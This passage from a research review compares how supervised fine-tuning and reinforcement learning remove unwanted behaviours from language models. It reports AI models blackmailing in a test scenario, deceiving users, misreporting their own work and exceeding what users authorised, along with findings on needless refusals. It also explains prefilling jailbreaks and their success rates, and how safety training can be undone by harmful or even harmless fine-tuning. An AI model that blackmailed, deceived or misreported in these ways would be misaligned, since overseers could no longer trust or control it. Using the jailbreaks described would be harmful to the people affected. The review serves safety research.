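Another candidate is *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated text. Researchers have found this effect when the student and teacher start from the same initial parameters, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. A third possibility is that the model learned a single "Gemini" character in pretraining and that any Gemini-like data brings it out. If so, the three traits should rise and fall together, but they don't.

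Two explanations remain. The filter may miss very mild examples of a trait, which then grows stronger. Or the model may infer from all its training answers what sort of assistant would write them, then behave like that assistant in situations the data don't cover. This second explanation resembles OpenAI's persona explanation of emergent misalignment. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which the team regards as mild evidence for the second explanation.

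The blackmail results are harder to interpret. The team think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but almost every swap they tried affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each refused by one of the two models, raised the rate. Role-play may be one of several causes.

Olmo itself rarely notices the opportunity to blackmail, which is probably why it doesn't do so. That doesn't explain the improvement in Gemini, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on the Olmo answers but was the least likely to act on it.

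In these experiments, SFT introduced the unwanted behaviour through the same mechanism that makes it useful for removing such behaviour. The team observe that once a teacher model has a behaviour, perhaps through RL, later models can acquire it more easily through SFT. This makes the boundary between SFT and RL less clear. If Gemini's SFT data include answers from earlier Gemini models trained with RL, some of what the SFT-only versions learned, good and bad, may have originated in RL.

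### What worked across ten alignment failures

The Gemini experiments show where behaviour comes from in one company's pipeline. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines which methods change behaviour after ordinary post-training. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested 1,601 training methods for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts. Each target model was a released chat model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that already showed the fault.

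Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor and could not use text from a stronger model. Scores were based on how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen.

About 56% of the methods used SFT, 28% used preference methods such as DPO, and 14% used self-distillation. RL was rare because it needs more computing time than the rules allowed. These shares partly reflect what earlier papers recommend, so they are weak evidence of what works best. But for jailbreaks and for hiding uncertainty, the automated researchers switched from SFT to preference methods partway through because the preference methods scored better. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference methods, mostly DPO.

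For deception, the winning method was SFT on the model's own answers, and it closed 82% of the gap. The fault in question was that Gemma-2-2B would state a fact correctly, then contradict it when a user applied pressure. The method worked as follows:

1. Ask the model a plain question and save its answer.
2. Add pressure to the question, such as a promised tip for a pleasing reply, and train the model to give the saved answer anyway.
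3. Show the model a passage containing a false statement, and train it to correct the statement before continuing.
4. Show it the same passage with a true statement, and train it to continue normally.
5. Mix in harmless instructions that it should still obey.

The matched passages in steps 3 and 4 differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The best human proposal also trained the model on its own honest answers, so careful design of the examples seems to have mattered a great deal.

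Sycophancy gave a different result. The team ran the search again on Qwen3.5-2B with restrictions on the training method or the data.

| What the automated researchers could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT with KL self-distillation, on any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In KL self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next token, whereas SFT trains it on one correct token at each step. For example, the copy's prompt might leave out the user's opinion while the model's prompt includes it. The best unrestricted method also altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic.

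Ordinary SFT was less of a failure than the table suggests. It reduced sycophancy in feedback on users' work, closing 41% of the gap with public data, but had little effect on sycophancy about personal disputes, where it closed only 1.5%. The overall score is a geometric mean, which stays low if any one result is low. The geometric mean of these two results is about 8%, while their ordinary average is about 21%.

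Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data, but they treat their study as a case study because it covers one fault and one model, with a single run per restriction. The deception result, where SFT did very well, is a good reason not to generalise from their conclusion.

Scores for following instructions also fell after the repairs on all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop on all ten is unlikely to be chance. In a separate search on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the methods with the highest safety scores failed a check for needless refusals.

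The study provides almost no evidence on whether RL would have done better, and the team did not test whether the repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks.

### Faults that survive the whole pipeline

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried their approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received initial supervised training, including some data on alignment, but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote about 2,400 training examples from templates and public data. After training on these examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

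The comparison is biased towards the small dataset, because Sonnet 5 chose that dataset by repeatedly running the same kind of audit. But the early version of Claude still needed improvement after its initial supervised training, whereas SFT-only Gemini already scored about as well as the finished model. The Gemini result may therefore not hold for Claude, although the study doesn't report how much of Anthropic's later training is RL.

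Developers who fix a fault in a commercial model often change several stages at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Anthropic found during training that its Claude 4 models had several alignment problems, including harmful behaviour when acting as agents. It then changed its training data, RL environments and rewards, and reports that models since Claude Opus 4.5 are substantially better aligned.

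A full pipeline can also make behaviour worse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It was also less likely to leave tasks unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Rewards for finishing tasks could produce both changes, but that is a guess. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the decision, so the case doesn't show whether SFT, RL or another stage caused the changes.

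## Does either method change the underlying policy, or only its outputs?

Both methods change the policy whenever they change the outputs, because a policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs. If a model used to insult users in 10% of its answers and now does so in 1%, it has a different policy. People who worry that training "only changed the outputs" usually mean that the old behaviour could return on a different kind of prompt, after further training, or when someone alters the model's internal activity.

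Safety training often leaves the old behaviour recoverable. The clearest evidence for this comes from models trained with both SFT and RLHF, and most studies that compare how training methods change a model's internals leave out RL. So there is no good evidence yet that either method changes the model more deeply than the other.

### Safety that is a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this *shallow safety alignment*. Suppose a pretrained model, when asked for dangerous instructions, starts 90% of its replies with "Sure", gives the instructions in 90% of those, and never gives them after any other opening. Overall, it gives them in 81% of its replies. If training cut the chance of "Sure" to 0.1% and changed nothing else,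 the model would give the instructions less than once in a thousand replies and pass almost any ordinary test. But anyone who could make the reply start with "Sure" would still get them 90% of the time.

To see whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models they came from. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests, then ran both versions of each model over these answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model already well into a harmful answer would continue it much as the pretrained model would.

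The pretrained models also rarely gave harmful answers when the start of a refusal was written for them. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

The chat version of Llama refused nearly all the harmful requests when it wrote the whole answer itself. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the start of the answer, it continued with harmful content 42% of the time after five harmful tokens and 57% of the time after 40. This is more direct evidence than the KL divergence, which also reflects differences in tone and formatting. Neither test separates the effects of SFT and RLHF.

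### Why the training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues give a different reason for each method. In SFT, people don't naturally write examples that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises the text that would follow it.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason: the SFT gradient is large only for tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. The first word of a refusal may be unlikely, but if the rest is then easy to predict, with probabilities near 0.99, those tokens have gradients of about 0.01 and teach the model almost nothing.

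Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, which is too strong. In their measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, which would roughly halve the gradient rather than eliminate it. Much of the remaining uncertainty is probably about wording, since a refusal can continue in many ways, so the later gradient may mostly teach style. The argument therefore explains some of the shallowness in SFT and DPO, but Lyu and colleagues don't analyse RL.

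### Does RL have the same weakness?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues claim in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that SFT, RLHF and DPO all share the weakness. They argue that every method trains a model one token at a time, and that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence everything after them. On this account, the model's predictions for later tokens stay close to those of the pretrained model.

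Bach and colleagues start from the SFT loss, which they describe as the objective of all such training. RL has a different objective, because it weights each sampled token's gradient by an advantage that can be negative. They also define a measure of gradient size at each position, but they report no values for it in the main text, and they didn't run RL to check the claim.

When GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, that score counts equally for every token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that in RLHF, one update pushes nearly all the tokens in the same direction if the algorithm's estimates of expected reward are small compared with the reward itself.

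RL doesn't necessarily train the whole answer evenly, because the updates to later tokens can cancel out. Suppose every answer that starts with "Sure" gets a reward of −1, and the next word is "first" half the time and "begin" the other half. When the model samples "first", training lowers that word's logit by 0.5. When it samples "begin", training raises the logit of "first" by the same amount. On average, nothing changes after "Sure", and the model only learns to say "Sure" less often.

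*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The gradient concentrates on the positions that determine whether the answer is harmful and vanishes after them. Similarly, Razin and colleagues showed that a model learns nothing from a prompt during RL when all its answers to that prompt earn the same reward. In Young's result, the "prompt" also includes the part of the answer already written.

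RL with a single score for the whole answer can therefore be shallow too, though not for the reason Bach and colleagues give. It can go deeper if the model sometimes recovers from a bad start. Suppose that 1% of answers open harmfully and the model recovers in 10% of those. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average gradient towards recovery is 0.01 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0018. If every training answer began from a harmful opening, the gradient would be 0.18, a hundred times larger. PEARL uses such openings, which may be why its repair of the insecure-code model lasted longer than ordinary GRPO's.

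RLHF has an extra problem if its reward model scores answers mainly on how they begin. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues report that the difference between preferred and rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such pairs might give a good score to an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the instructions anyway. A judge that checks the whole answer for harmful content should catch this.

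Newer models have this weakness too. In tests by Bach and colleagues, which used longer harmful openings, prefilling succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96% against Qwen3-8B. Both models had further training after SFT, but it had not fixed the problem.

### What deeper training changed

Qi and colleagues then tried to deepen Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training with SFT alone. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training samples, the model was given up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to continue with the refusal. In the other half, it was trained to refuse from the start. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's own original answers, to keep it useful.

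| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computer-optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling repeatedly with different settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence from the pretrained model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. The model remained almost as useful. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

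DPO can also make deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains with DPO in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 after staged training and 3.3 after standard DPO. So the depth of a change depends heavily on the training data and how developers use it, and SFT is not inherently shallow.

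A deeper change to the policy does not necessarily remove the unwanted behaviour. Qi and colleagues' retrained model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless examples, but fine-tuning on harmful ones could still make it unsafe.

### Comparing refusals from the inside

Two methods could make a model refuse equally often but in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for such differences in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the pretrained models with ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, or the preference method ORPO. They left out RL because it generates its own data during training, which would have made the comparison less even.

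| Model and training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, pretrained | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, pretrained | 33.3% | 17.2% |
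| Qwen, SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The harmful requests include several kinds of jailbreak, and the harmless ones only sound dangerous. ORPO did well here, but it also had more relevant data. Both forms of SFT used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety collection. Differences inside the models could also come from the data.

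They first computed a *refusal direction*. They recorded a model's internal activity on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, averaged each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a vector at each layer that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions.

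In all three models, the arrows after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the arrow after SFT with reasoning. This may be partly due to the format of the answers. Two of the reasoning-trained models consistently wrote a passage of thinking first, so at the end of the prompt they were about to write that passage rather than a refusal.

The second tool, *activation patching*, tests whether a part of the model affects its refusals. The researchers ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activity in one part with activity from a harmless prompt, and measured how the choice between refusing and complying changed. Suppose the model favours refusal by 6 logits on the harmful prompt and compliance by 2 on the harmless one. If patching one part reduces the preference for refusal from 6 to 2, that is half the distance from 6 to −2, so the part has an effect of 0.5.

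In Llama, the components that most influenced refusal varied with the training method. After SFT, the strongest influence came from a single attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, it came from an MLP, a block that processes each token separately, which strongly supported refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly over many components after both SFT and ORPO, while in Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

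Some of these details are also unstable. Gemma's component rankings after SFT and ORPO changed considerably when the researchers resampled their data. Across two runs, the same ORPO model switched between refusing and answering on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* agrees that post-training affects how concentrated refusal is inside a model, but attributes the differences to the training recipe, not the architecture. Both seem to matter in Nguyen and colleagues' results.

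Finally, they tried *steering*, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's activity while it writes. Steering the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal cut its needless refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only slightly more harmful answers. Steering Llama towards refusal quickly ruined the model. The version trained with ordinary SFT fell from 35.5% to zero on a set of exam questions when steered, so it would be hard to learn anything about its safety this way.

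Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested has all three properties developers want: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can be increased without losing ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They count needless refusals against ORPO, although ordinary SFT caused more of them in every model.

Their results are reasonable evidence that training changes how a model refuses. They are weaker evidence on whether the old tendency to comply has gone, because most of the measurements are of the new refusals.

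### How much does SFT change inside?

The answer can depend on how the change is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four separate tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. After the refusal training, the raw activity in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original model's, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. When Chopra passed the same activity through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into separate features, the similarity was only 0.71. For logical inference, the figures were 0.96 and 0.56.

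Cosine similarity can hide a small change when two lists share a large component. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the shared 100 their similarity is 0. A sparse autoencoder can reveal such differences. Chopra's autoencoders can also exaggerate them, because they were trained on the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

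Chopra also reports that safety training is unusual in changing mostly the early layers, based on 30 disrupted features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. However, Chopra selected ten features for each direction of change that a statistical test flagged as unusual, and the test flagged only three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the late layer more than the early one, as the other tasks did.

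The study covers only SFT and doesn't test the models' behaviour, so it can't show whether the changes made the models safer. For RL, the closest evidence about model internals is still the finding in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that RL preserved more of a small Qwen model's original circuits than SFT did, though that study wasn't about removing unwanted behaviour.

### What would show that a behaviour has gone?

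Behavioural tests can prove that a model still has a fault, but not that training has removed it. A single harmful answer after a prefilled opening shows that the model can still produce one. If the model passes 200 randomly chosen tests, developers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1.5%, but they learn very little about other kinds of prompt.

Relearning tests measure how quickly the behaviour returns. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model probably already had the knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so training only had to change how it began its answers. Six steps seem too few to learn how to answer 330 different dangerous requests. In a separate test, they limited changes to the first five tokens during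 similar training, and the rate reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

Quick relearning doesn't prove that the original mechanism survived, because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch. For comparison, researchers need to give the same training to a model that never had the fault. In the insecure-code experiment, the model repaired with SFT relearned the fault more slowly than an untouched model learned it.

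Slow relearning doesn't prove that a behaviour was removed, either. Constraining the first five tokens made the harmful behaviour much harder to bring back without removing anything from the model.

When a behaviour returns after harmless training, the evidence is more convincing, because the new examples can't have taught it. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, though Gemma's barely changed. The backdoor that came back when researchers undid the pirate training is similar evidence. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes alignment from both SFT and RLHF as often fragile in this way. Some researchers attribute the fragility to the geometry of the gradients, and others to a shift in the model's outputs.

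Measuring a model's internal activity can reveal information that its behaviour doesn't show, but that information need not affect what the model does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs that it recognises harm. The researchers took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it part-way through an answer. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly the activity at that marker separated harmful from harmless text. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal that an answer is harmful and still continue it.

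A changed representation can be equally misleading. In Chopra's study, code-related features made up 40% of the most disrupted features in a late layer after training on logical inference, a task that involves no code. This doesn't show that the model's attitude to programming had changed. To connect a feature with a disposition, researchers have to alter the feature and see whether the behaviour changes, preferably on prompts unlike those they used to find the feature.

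A model can also keep the ability to do harm after losing the inclination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that RL safety training makes refusals more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content. It infers this from research on reasoning and doesn't test it directly, and the same could be true of SFT on refusals. Training may have worked perfectly well even if the model still knows, for example, how to pick a lock. But if the model explains the method to a burglar as soon as someone types "Sure", the training has not changed its disposition enough.
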